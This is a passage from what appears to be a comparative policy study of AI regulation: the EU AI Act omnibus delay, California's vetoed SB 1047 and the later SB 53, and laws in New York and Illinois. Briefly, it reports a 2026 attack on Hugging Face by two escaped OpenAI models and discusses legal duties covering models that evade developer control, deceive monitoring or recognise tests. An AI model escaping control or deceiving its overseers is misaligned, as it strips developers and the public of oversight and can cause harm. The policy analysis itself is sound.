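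Draghi's evidence that Europe was behind was strong. ANSA (2024) reported that 61 percent of worldwide funding for leading AI start-ups went to American companies, 17 percent to Chinese ones and 6 percent to companies in the EU. These figures are weak evidence of the AI Act's effects, because it had entered into force only a month before the report and none of its duties applied yet. The prospect of the law may have put off investors, but Draghi's claim about its costs was still a forecast. When he returned to the subject a year later, he again cited a figure for the GDPR, which he said had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 percent compared with American ones.

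### The competitiveness programme and the liability proposal

The Commission adopted Draghi's diagnosis within months. In January 2025 it published the Competitiveness Compass, a plan that set a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25 percent, and by 35 percent for small and medium-sized firms. A policy paper on simpler rules followed on 11 February. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the later omnibus, cites Draghi for the view that accumulated rules have sometimes harmed competitiveness. It also quotes the EU's heads of government, who in October 2025 asked for further simplification packages, including one on digital rules, "to ensure Europe's competitiveness".

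Also in February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive. The proposal would have helped people who sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful output, a link that outsiders can rarely prove.

Vance's Paris speech against excessive regulation is very unlikely to have caused the announcement, which coincided with it, because the Commission plans its annual work programme over months. The official reason, that Parliament and Council had no foreseeable agreement on the text, was plausible, since the file had barely moved in more than two years. Opponents also argued that the EU's new product liability law, which covers software, made the proposal unnecessary. However, that law compensates people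 for harms such as injury and property damage, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool gets nothing from it.

The liability proposal counts as dropped on the outcome scale. The competitiveness programme probably made it easier to abandon, because the Commission was looking for proposals to cut, but deadlock explains about equally well why the Commission chose this one.

### What the Commission asked in 2025

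Officials gathered views on the AI Act in several ways. A questionnaire on the Commission's strategy for AI adoption, open from April to June 2025, drew 230 replies, 131 of them from companies and business associations. On 16 September the Commission opened a four-week call for evidence on the whole digital package, which also covered cookies, data and cybersecurity. Staff counted 512 replies. Officials also surveyed small firms and companies that had pledged to follow the Act early, and held an online discussion with ten business participants and two civil society organisations.

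Businesses and their associations sent 63 percent of the replies to the 2025 call for evidence, compared with 29 percent in the 2020 consultation on the White Paper. NGOs, trade unions and consumer organisations together sent 13 percent, about the same as civil society's share in 2020. The rise in the business share mostly reflects a drop in the share from private individuals, which fell from a third to a tenth.

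The Commission's questions had also changed. In 2020 it had asked people to rate the dangers of AI and the importance of possible requirements. In 2025, according to its staff, it asked about obstacles to implementing the Act, which parts caused particular difficulty, the cost of preparing for it, and what kinds of support would help. In Entman's terms, the Commission had changed its definition of the problem from AI to the AI Act.

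This has an innocent explanation, since officials putting a law into practice naturally ask what makes it hard to follow. But respondents who thought the Act too weak, or who worried about delay, could say so only in free text. Many did, and the staff document reports their objections.

### How officials estimated the savings

European Commission staff admitted that they had no reliable figures for the cost of complying with the Act, because most of the Act did not yet apply. They nonetheless estimated that the omnibus could save €297 million to €433 million a year, almost all of it from two measures.

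For the delay, they started from the estimate in the original 2021 impact assessment, which put the cost of high-risk duties at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus €100 million for verification. They then assumed that working without standards would raise these costs by 34 percent:

0.34 × (€100 million to €500 million + €100 million) = €68 million to €204 million

The 34 percent came from the survey of companies that had pledged to comply early. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80 percent, 13 percent expected 50 to 80 percent, 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent, and the rest gave no figure. Counting the first group as 80 percent, the next two at their midpoints and the rest as zero gives an average of exactly 34 percent. The unrounded shares are all multiples of one fifteenth and the whole survey had only 44 respondents, so either 15 or 30 companies answered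 this question. The staff also listed the saving as recurring, although it can last only while the standards are missing.

The other large item was €223 million from removing companies' duty to ensure that their employees understand AI well enough, which the Act calls AI literacy. The staff assumed that this duty cost each of 222,750 companies €1,000 a year.

The staff gave no figure for the harm that might happen during the delay. They acknowledged that postponement could hold back the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate, partly because unworkable rules would restrict companies' freedom to do business. As one would expect under the competitiveness frame, they roughly estimated the regulatory burden but acknowledged the downside of delay only in words.

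The European Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment for its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The proposal calls the amendments technical and says there were no policy options that the Commission could "meaningfully" test and compare. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, rejected this and accused the Commission of using a procedure for minor corrections to make far-reaching changes. The criticism is fair, at least for the delay, because businesses had suggested several options in the call for evidence, including a year without penalties, postponements of 6 to 24 months, and different dates for different industries.

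### "Stop the clock"

Companies had campaigned for a delay before the Commission opened that call. On 3 July 2025 the heads of nearly 50 European companies published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Governments had discussed the idea too. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a Polish government paper that suggested delaying parts of the Act, as the EU had already done with its corporate sustainability rules.

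The signatories included Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Carrefour and Mistral. They accepted the Act's principles but warned that unclear and overlapping rules would endanger "the development of European champions" and prevent other industries from using AI on the scale global competition required. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* shows that they wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They wanted time both to prepare and for "further simplification of the new rules".

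The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "There is no stop the clock," and also ruled out a grace period, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Virkkunen was less definite, saying she would decide by the end of August if standards and guidelines were not ready.

On 9 July, 52 organisations, experts and academics wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay. EDRi, a digital rights network that co-signed the letter, summarises it in *Open letter* (2025). The signatories demanded that the Act be enforced, and that any changes be based on evidence, an impact assessment and an open consultation. They defended the Act as hard-won legal protections for people. The summary does not mention catastrophic risk.

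Replies to the Commission's consultations divided along similar lines. In June, a month before the letters, AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, opened its *Public consultation on Apply AI Strategy* (2025) with Draghi's report and called simplifying the Act "necessary for the EU to reclaim its competitiveness". The European AI Forum, writing on behalf of start-ups, complained in *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) that duplicate paperwork slowed innovation and limited their global competitiveness. The civil liberties group Liberties took the other side and stated its main argument in its title, *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation*.

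The small firms that businesses cited in their arguments were less interested in changing the law. Many of those that answered the call for evidence asked for guidance, support tools and subsidised assessments. According to the staff document, respondents of all kinds wanted a targeted approach and no major overhaul of the Act. NGOs and consumer groups also argued that postponing the rules could discourage companies from investing in compliance.

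### From the proposal to the final law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules, but the length of the delay was uncertain. Once the Commission decided that enough standards or other support existed, companies would have six months to comply for systems in listed areas, such as hiring, and a year for safety parts of regulated products. If it never made that decision, the rules would apply in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that companies therefore faced a deadline that could move.

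Neither industry nor consumer groups were happy with the proposal. The lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, wanted bolder changes, including a higher computing threshold for systemic risk. In Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

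By February 2026, national governments had produced 226 pages of comments and amendments, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. The Council adopted its position on 13 March and Parliament on 26 March. By April both preferred fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted, but they disagreed about AI in products that already had their own safety laws. This dispute delayed a deal that negotiators had hoped to reach in late April.

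Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The two members who led Parliament's work gave different reasons for supporting it. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, said in Parliament's announcement that Europe needed to "promote innovation, support startups and scaleups" to become an AI continent. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, stressed the new ban on AI systems that make fake nude images of real people.

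Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June. The law firm Cooley reports that it was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

| Change | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
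| Delayed | High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Delayed | High-risk systems in safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Delayed | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Narrowed | AI literacy | Companies ensure a sufficient level among staff | Companies take measures to support it |
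| Narrowed | Definition of a safety part | Broad and unclear | Leaves out functions that only assist users or improve performance, if their failure endangers nobody |
| Narrowed | Registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Full entry in EU database | Shorter entry |
| Moved | AI in machinery | High-risk duties of the AI Act | Machinery law, with matching duties by 2 August 2028 |
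| Left alone | General-purpose models, including systemic risk | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Same |
| Left alone | Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| Added | Ban on systems that make non-consensual nude images or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission wanted to abolish the registration duty and move responsibility for AI literacy from companies to governments. Parliament and the Council kept both duties in weaker form. They also gave companies two months less to mark AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed. But they went further than the Commission in cutting requirements for machinery. A forklift with an AI braking system now falls mainly under the machinery law, and workers depend on the Commission to write equivalent duties into that law by August 2028.

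The delay will also permanently exempt some products. If a company sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a private employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 that has never met the Act's requirements, because its developer first sold it in November 2027. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, as the original Act required. The original Act had a similar exemption for older systems, but the delay extends it to products first sold during the additional sixteen months.

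### A ban inside a simplification law

The prohibition on fake nude images shows that a new safety duty could still pass during a deregulation campaign. It covers systems built to produce such images. It also covers any other system that foreseeably and repeatably produces them, unless the provider has taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Developers of general image generators must therefore keep up with the state of the art in safeguards.

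The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the ban by the severe harm to victims, especially women and children. It adds that the ban would clarify providers' obligations, "thereby addressing implementation challenges". The second reason is strained, but it made the ban fit a law about simplification. The harm was already widespread and its victims were easy to identify, so supporters could easily prove it was real. Hardly any company would want to defend such products in public. Supporters of duties to prevent loss of control over AI have had neither of these advantages.

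### Whether late standards explain the delay

Good evidence supports the standards explanation. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, and they missed the deadline of 31 August 2025. Companies can comply without standards, but they have to work out for themselves what a requirement such as "robustness" means for their product, and some also lose the option of checking their own compliance. In the spring questionnaire, 62 companies that develop AI (77.5 percent of those who answered) named missing standards and guidance as their main obstacle. Many governments had also failed to appoint the authorities meant to supervise the rules and approve outside assessors.

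The sequence of events also supports this. In early July 2025, competitiveness arguments were already prominent, and the Commission refused to delay the rules. In November it proposed a delay. In between, the standards deadline passed, Draghi gave a September speech asking for a pause in the high-risk rules, according to Euronews (2025), and heads of government made their October request. The speech and the request repeated arguments the Commission had heard before, while the missed deadline was new.

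Legislators officially justified the new dates by citing the lack of standards, guidance and national authorities. They used the phrase "enhance competitiveness and innovation" for a different measure, a request for joint standards to help companies that must follow both the AI Act and product safety laws.

If late standards had been the only reason for the delay, it would have ended a fixed time after the standards appeared and covered only the duties that depended on them. The Commission could meanwhile have written its own technical specifications, which the Act allows when standards are late. Or it could have let the duties start on time and suspended the fines for a year, as some companies had suggested.

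The November proposal came close to this on timing, because it tied the start of the rules to the Commission's finding that support was ready, but the final law sets fixed dates. If the standards bodies finish early in 2027, companies can still wait until December, and if they finish in 2028, the rules for listed areas will already apply without the standards. Fixed dates also protect the rules against another open-ended delay, so they do not prove that competitiveness was the real motive. Legislators gave legal certainty as their reason, which is believable.

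The lack of technical standards explains the rest of the package much less well. Companies don't need a technical standard to train staff or fill in a database entry. The Commission's staff estimated that registering a system that its provider considers exempt would take two and a half hours and cost €100. Abolishing that duty would have saved companies across the EU at most €148,500 a year. That burden was too small to have been the main objection to keeping a public record of the companies that had exempted themselves, and the Commission was looking for duties to remove.

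Some lobbyists wanted the delay to lead to more changes. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (February 2026) argued that once the deadline was no longer imminent, legislators could assess whether the Act worked and where it needed improvement. The Commission had already begun a wider review of the EU's digital laws, the Digital Fitness Check, to test how they support competitiveness. The Commission may propose further amendments before the high-risk duties have been in force long enough to measure their benefits.

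Missing standards therefore explain why the delay happened and probably most of its length. The competitiveness frame better explains why the Commission used the occasion to cut duties unrelated to standards. It may also have influenced how the Commission dealt with the missing standards, since officials who see regulation mainly as a burden tend to postpone a duty before they try to supply the standards it needs.

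### Why high-risk duties moved and systemic-risk duties did not

Legislators postponed duties that protect job applicants, patients and factory workers from everyday harms, but left others unchanged, including testing for loss of control. This is the opposite of what we would expect if competitiveness arguments hit catastrophic-risk measures hardest.

Draghi's influence does not explain which rules the Commission chose to change in the omnibus. His 2024 example of an excessive rule was the threshold for systemic risk, which the Commission never proposed to change. By September 2025 he had turned to the high-risk rules and remarked that codes of practice had "clarified responsibilities". The Commission may have influenced his thinking on this as much as he influenced the Commission's.

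The standards explanation fits the facts much better. Developers of the most capable models had a finished code of practice from July 2025, so they could not argue that they lacked guidance on how to comply. They also dealt with a single regulator, the AI Office, which already existed. Their duties had applied since August 2025, three months before the Commission's proposal, so legislators would have had to suspend rules already in force. That is harder to present as a technical adjustment than moving a future date.

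The high-risk rules also affect far more companies than the rules for models above the systemic-risk threshold. The staff assumed that 222,750 companies use AI, that a third of them also develop it, and that a tenth of those developers make high-risk systems, which implies about 7,400 providers of high-risk systems in the EU. Employers, banks, schools and public authorities that use such systems also have duties. Only a handful of developers, most of them American, have models above the systemic-risk threshold. Most signatories of the July letter were manufacturers, retailers and start-ups with little reason to care about that threshold, although they also asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models.

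The requests to raise the threshold help distinguish between these explanations, because a higher threshold is unrelated to missing standards. According to European Commission staff, the requests came from "several large businesses or associations (especially non-European)". The Commission did not act on them in the omnibus. A higher threshold would mainly have helped foreign competitors, so an official who wanted to help European companies had little reason to raise it. The same consideration had made it easy for France, Germany and Italy to accept the threshold in 2023. The Commission's inaction is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the Commission can change the threshold later through a delegated act, without the omnibus.

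Fear of catastrophe may also have protected the systemic-risk duties, but the official reasons show little sign of it. The attack on Hugging Face cannot have contributed, because it became public only after the law was signed.

The omnibus strengthened the AI Office, at least on paper. The Office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. The Commission justified these wider powers on grounds of efficiency and simplification. Its staff calculated that central supervision would need 55 people, compared with at least 117 if every country did the work itself, which would save €3.7 million a year. Companies would deal with one authority instead of 27. The proposal estimated that the Commission would need 53 more staff for the new tasks and could find 15 of them by moving people from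 other work.

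## California's vetoed safety bill of 2024 and the law that followed

Four weeks after the EU AI Act entered into force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most capable AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Wiener had written to deal with the same risks.

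Of the seven cases, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the state, the bills' author, the governor and the majority party stayed the same while the duties changed a great deal.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. President Biden's reporting order used the same computing threshold. The bill also covered fine-tuned versions of these models, meaning versions trained further on additional data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

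Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for much beyond training and evaluation. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

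The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and committed what would be a serious crime if a person did it. This last category did not require a hostile user, so it covered the worst results of misalignment, although the bill never used that word.

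The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue developers. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to the public, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. Courts would have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

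### Claims about competitiveness

OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, and that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote that Chinese companies were catching up quickly and that this was "the worst time" for new burdens. Another investor, Y Combinator, organised a letter with more than 140 technology companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Both investors presented themselves as defenders of start-ups, but Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* points out that both owned stakes in OpenAI.

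Members of Congress made the argument too. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. OpenAI quoted this warning two weeks later.

People disagreed about whether a company could avoid the bill by leaving California. Four professors who supported it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, said it applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company could escape it only by giving up the world's fifth-largest economy. Andreessen Horowitz thought that California could not regulate developers outside the state, so they could avoid the bill by leaving. The bill's definition of a developer did not mention California, and courts would probably have had to settle the question.

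Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) also answered the claim about start-ups in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They argued that hardly any start-up could spend $100 million on training one model, and that large developers had already promised to take many of the precautions in the bill. They also used the trust version of the competitiveness frame, arguing that basic safety checks would give the public the confidence that AI companies need.

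Both sides used security arguments. OpenAI argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, and that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them while states do not. Anthropic (2024) agreed that such risks might in theory be best handled federally, but it thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years and expected Congress to act too late.

### Claims about workability

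Other objections were about whether anyone could comply. The Washington Examiner quoted a Meta executive's complaint that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Lofgren agreed that there were no standardised tests yet to confirm that a model could cause a critical harm. She also thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. European companies later objected to the AI Act's high-risk rules because standards were missing, with more success.

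Some of these objections were wrong. Andreessen Horowitz pointed to three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as a sign that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. But the bill applied that threshold only to fine-tuning a model it already covered, and none of the three had taken 10^26 operations to train. The firm had a stronger case when it objected that company officers would have to certify uncertain risks under penalty of perjury.

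In August, legislators fixed problems of this kind by removing the perjury clause, dropping a planned state division for frontier models (the most capable ones) and limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it still had doubts about the audits.

The amendments had less effect on people who argued from competitiveness. OpenAI sent its letter after the changes and did not discuss them. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both Californian Democrats in Congress, acknowledged "great improvements" but still opposed the bill, partly because America's lead over China was not guaranteed. Amending a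 bill can fix an unclear definition but would not satisfy somebody who thinks a state should not regulate these models at all.

Opponents also objected that the danger was speculative. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical", and Lofgren contrasted them with demonstrable risks such as discrimination and misinformation. Bengio and colleagues replied that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That doesn't follow, because tests and audits cost money even if the disaster never happens. Their better argument was that waiting for proof was risky, because the science was uncertain and the harm could arrive within years.

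### What Newsom rejected

Newsom (2024) accepted in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the state senate that catastrophic risk was a proper concern for the state. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and wrote that safety protocols must be adopted, with severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or thought California had no role in national security, which meant rejecting NetChoice's main point and much of OpenAI's.

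Newsom objected to how the bill regulated AI. He thought a threshold based on cost and computation could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to the basic functions of large systems. He also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

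Newsom began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he said the bill might curtail innovation. He did not mention China or companies leaving the state. The bill's sponsors cited the same figure in their statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), to argue that the veto was a setback for responsible AI development worldwide.

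Uptake of the competitiveness argument was therefore slight, at least in public. The demand for demonstrated risk is easier to trace. Lofgren wrote in August that she supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words in September to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. The match could be a coincidence, or the phrase could be a stock expression among Democratic staff. Either way, requiring demonstrable risk put the burden of proof on the bill's supporters.

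Newsom's objection also fits the innovation frame poorly. He faulted the bill for ignoring smaller models, which someone worried about start-ups would want left alone. He never said that the audits, the shutdown requirement or the liability rules went too far. Business groups supplied the economic reading. The state chamber of commerce, CalChamber, thanked him and said the bill would have put California's position as a global hub of innovation at "tremendous risk".

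Newsom may instead have vetoed the bill because its opponents had access to him, and the record doesn't rule this out. Eight members of Congress from his own party had asked him for a veto, as had major companies and investors. They may have persuaded him with arguments he preferred not to repeat publicly.

### The working group and the case for evidence

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that a group of experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The three leaders published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments.

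Commenters on the draft report asked for different things. In *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, the AI Alliance asked the experts to explain why new rules were needed, since existing laws could cover many cases. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working*, raised liability and insurance, which would make developers pay for harm rather than just describe it. In a separate comment, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) recommended stronger protection for employees who report dangers and framed it as a "light-touch, innovation-friendly" measure.

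The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. It said policymakers should consider evidence from simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, as well as from harms that have already happened. For example, nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. The report also used the tobacco and energy industries to show what can go wrong when companies control the evidence about their own products.

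The California Report on Frontier AI Policy classed AI-aided hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks with unclear but growing evidence, and said the evidence had grown even since the report's draft. Anthropic, for example, had added safeguards to a new model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Researchers had also found models that seemed to recognise when they were being tested, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

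The working group argued that the shortage of evidence, which opponents had cited in 2024 as a reason not to legislate, justified laws that would produce more of it. These laws would require developers to disclose what they know, report incidents and allow outside checks. The group called this approach "trust but verify".

The experts also appealed to competitiveness, but to support safety measures rather than oppose them, much as the European Commission had in 2020. They warned that a serious safety failure could damage the credibility of American AI abroad just as other countries were choosing which products to adopt.

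But an argument based on missing information supports publishing test results much more strongly than it supports a shutdown requirement or a ban on releasing a dangerous model, because neither of those produces much evidence.

### Which duties survived

SB 53 became law in 2025 (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*). The table uses the final text of SB 1047 as the baseline.

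| Measure | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Kept, with a different test of size |
| Safety plan | Protocol in place before training, published with redactions | Published framework that the developer must follow | Kept in lighter form |
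| Risk tests before release | Required | Developer describes its approach and publishes a summary of results | Weakened |
| Ban on release if risk is unreasonable | Yes | None | Dropped |
| Ability to shut down the model | Required | None | Dropped |
| Yearly independent audit | From 2026 | Developer discloses how far outside evaluators were involved | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Weakened |
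| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents | Narrowed |
| Risks from internal use | Assess before most internal uses | Send the state summaries of assessments, normally every three months | Kept in lighter form |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training computation cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | Weakened |

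SB 53 is more than a disclosure law, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined. But a fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. The developer also writes the framework, and can change it by publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic warned of this weakness in 2024, saying that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes.

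SB 53 kept more of the vetoed bill's coverage of catastrophic and alignment risk than of its remedies. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The possible causes include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must also report when a model deceives them to defeat their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

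*SB 53* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025) quotes the tech industry association Chamber of Progress, which objected that evasion of human control was a "highly abstract" risk. Legislators kept the risk in the bill and also required developers to plan for models that circumvent oversight during internal use, the area where the EU's rules are weakest.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by two escaped OpenAI models shows how much the weaker reporting duty could matter. Nobody was reported injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so under SB 53 the attack would probably count as a critical incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself. SB 1047's broader definition included any behaviour that a model engaged in on its own, without a user's request, and that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

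Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 do not explain well why he signed SB 53. The new law uses the same computing threshold he had criticised, adds a revenue test that leaves out even more small developers, and takes no more account of where a system is used than SB 1047 did. He may have minded the crude threshold less because the duties attached to it were light, which would suggest that he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about how the law selected models.

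Lofgren and Eshoo's August 2024 letter is a better guide to the contents of SB 53. They wrote that they could support whistleblower protection, public reporting and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. SB 53 contains all three measures and little else.

The removal of the audit requirement is harder to explain. An earlier version of SB 53, as summarised by LegiPlex, required annual audits, and the working group had favoured outside evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The legislature copied this sentence almost word for word into the findings of SB 53 but left out third-party evaluations. The call for evidence can't have been the reason, because audits would have produced evidence.

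### The innovation frame among supporters

SB 53's supporters described it in the language of its opponents. A coalition led by the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, called it a "low-burden transparency and reporting regime" that would strengthen the AI ecosystem. It stressed that the bill would impose nothing on smaller companies and that CalCompute would help start-ups. In the law's findings, legislators praised California's leadership in AI and said they wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier.

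Supporters had used this language in 2024 as well, so it does not by itself explain why the 2025 bill passed. SB 1047 had "innovation" in its title, offered the same computing cluster and opened with nearly the same praise for the state. Wiener called it a "light touch, basic safety bill", according to Fortune (2024), and Bengio and colleagues described it as "remarkably light-touch". The description was more believable in 2025 because the duties were lighter. The innovation framing had not been enough to save SB 1047's audits or its release ban.

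### What else had changed by 2025

The legislature passed both bills. The Senate vote on SB 1047 was 30 to 9, according to the wiki article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and its final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Most senators had therefore been willing to accept SB 1047's audits and release ban, despite the warnings about China and departing companies.

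The companies' positions changed. The official list of SB 53's opponents included the state chamber of commerce and several technology associations, but no leading AI developer under its own name. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all signed the safety chapter of the EU code of practice. The code is considerably more demanding than SB 53, so the Californian duties added little work for these companies. Some developers may still have opposed the bill through their associations, which does less damage to a company's reputation than opposing it openly.

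In 2024 OpenAI could point to Biden's executive order and the AI Safety Institute as the start of a federal system. A year later President Trump had revoked the order and the institute had become CAISI. Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* reported that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation when the working group published its findings. Newsom had written in his veto message that California might be justified in acting alone, especially if Congress did not act, so by his own reasoning the case for a state law was stronger in 2025 than in 2024.

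Because so much changed between the vetoed bill and the later law, comparing them can't isolate how framing affected the governor's decision. The comparison does show that an official can accept loss of control over AI as a legitimate subject for legislation and still reject most of the duties meant to prevent it.

### New York and Illinois

When Bommasani and colleagues published their findings, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that combined published safety protocols with yearly third-party audits. The two states eventually enacted different laws.

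Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of California's SB 53. From January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, the deadline California had dropped, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, and the act no longer requires a yearly audit.

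Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law is a clear counterexample to the idea that American legislators will accept only disclosure. Disclosure lets outsiders read what a company says about its safety work, while an auditor can check the company's records to find out whether it did that work.

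One plausible reason for the difference is that Illinois had less to lose. California's politicians had to consider the threat that AI companies would leave, but most of the leading developers have no headquarters in Illinois to move. To leave, they would have to stop serving customers there, which would cost them more. Timing probably helped too, because by 2026 California already required developers to publish frameworks, so an auditor would have something definite to check. In 2024, Anthropic had worried that auditors would measure compliance with vague language about "reasonable care".

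The Illinois audits don't start until 2028, which gives auditors time to develop methods and Congress time to override the law before the first audit.

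## The 2025 consultation on the US AI Action Plan

In the spring of 2025, while California's working group was revising its draft, White House officials had more than 10,000 public comments on federal AI policy to read. They had requested the comments to help write an AI Action Plan, which came out that July. The plan would influence how much safety work the government did itself, and why. No binding safety duty depended on the comments, because President Trump had already revoked Biden's AI order, including its reporting requirement for very large models.

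### A question about dominance

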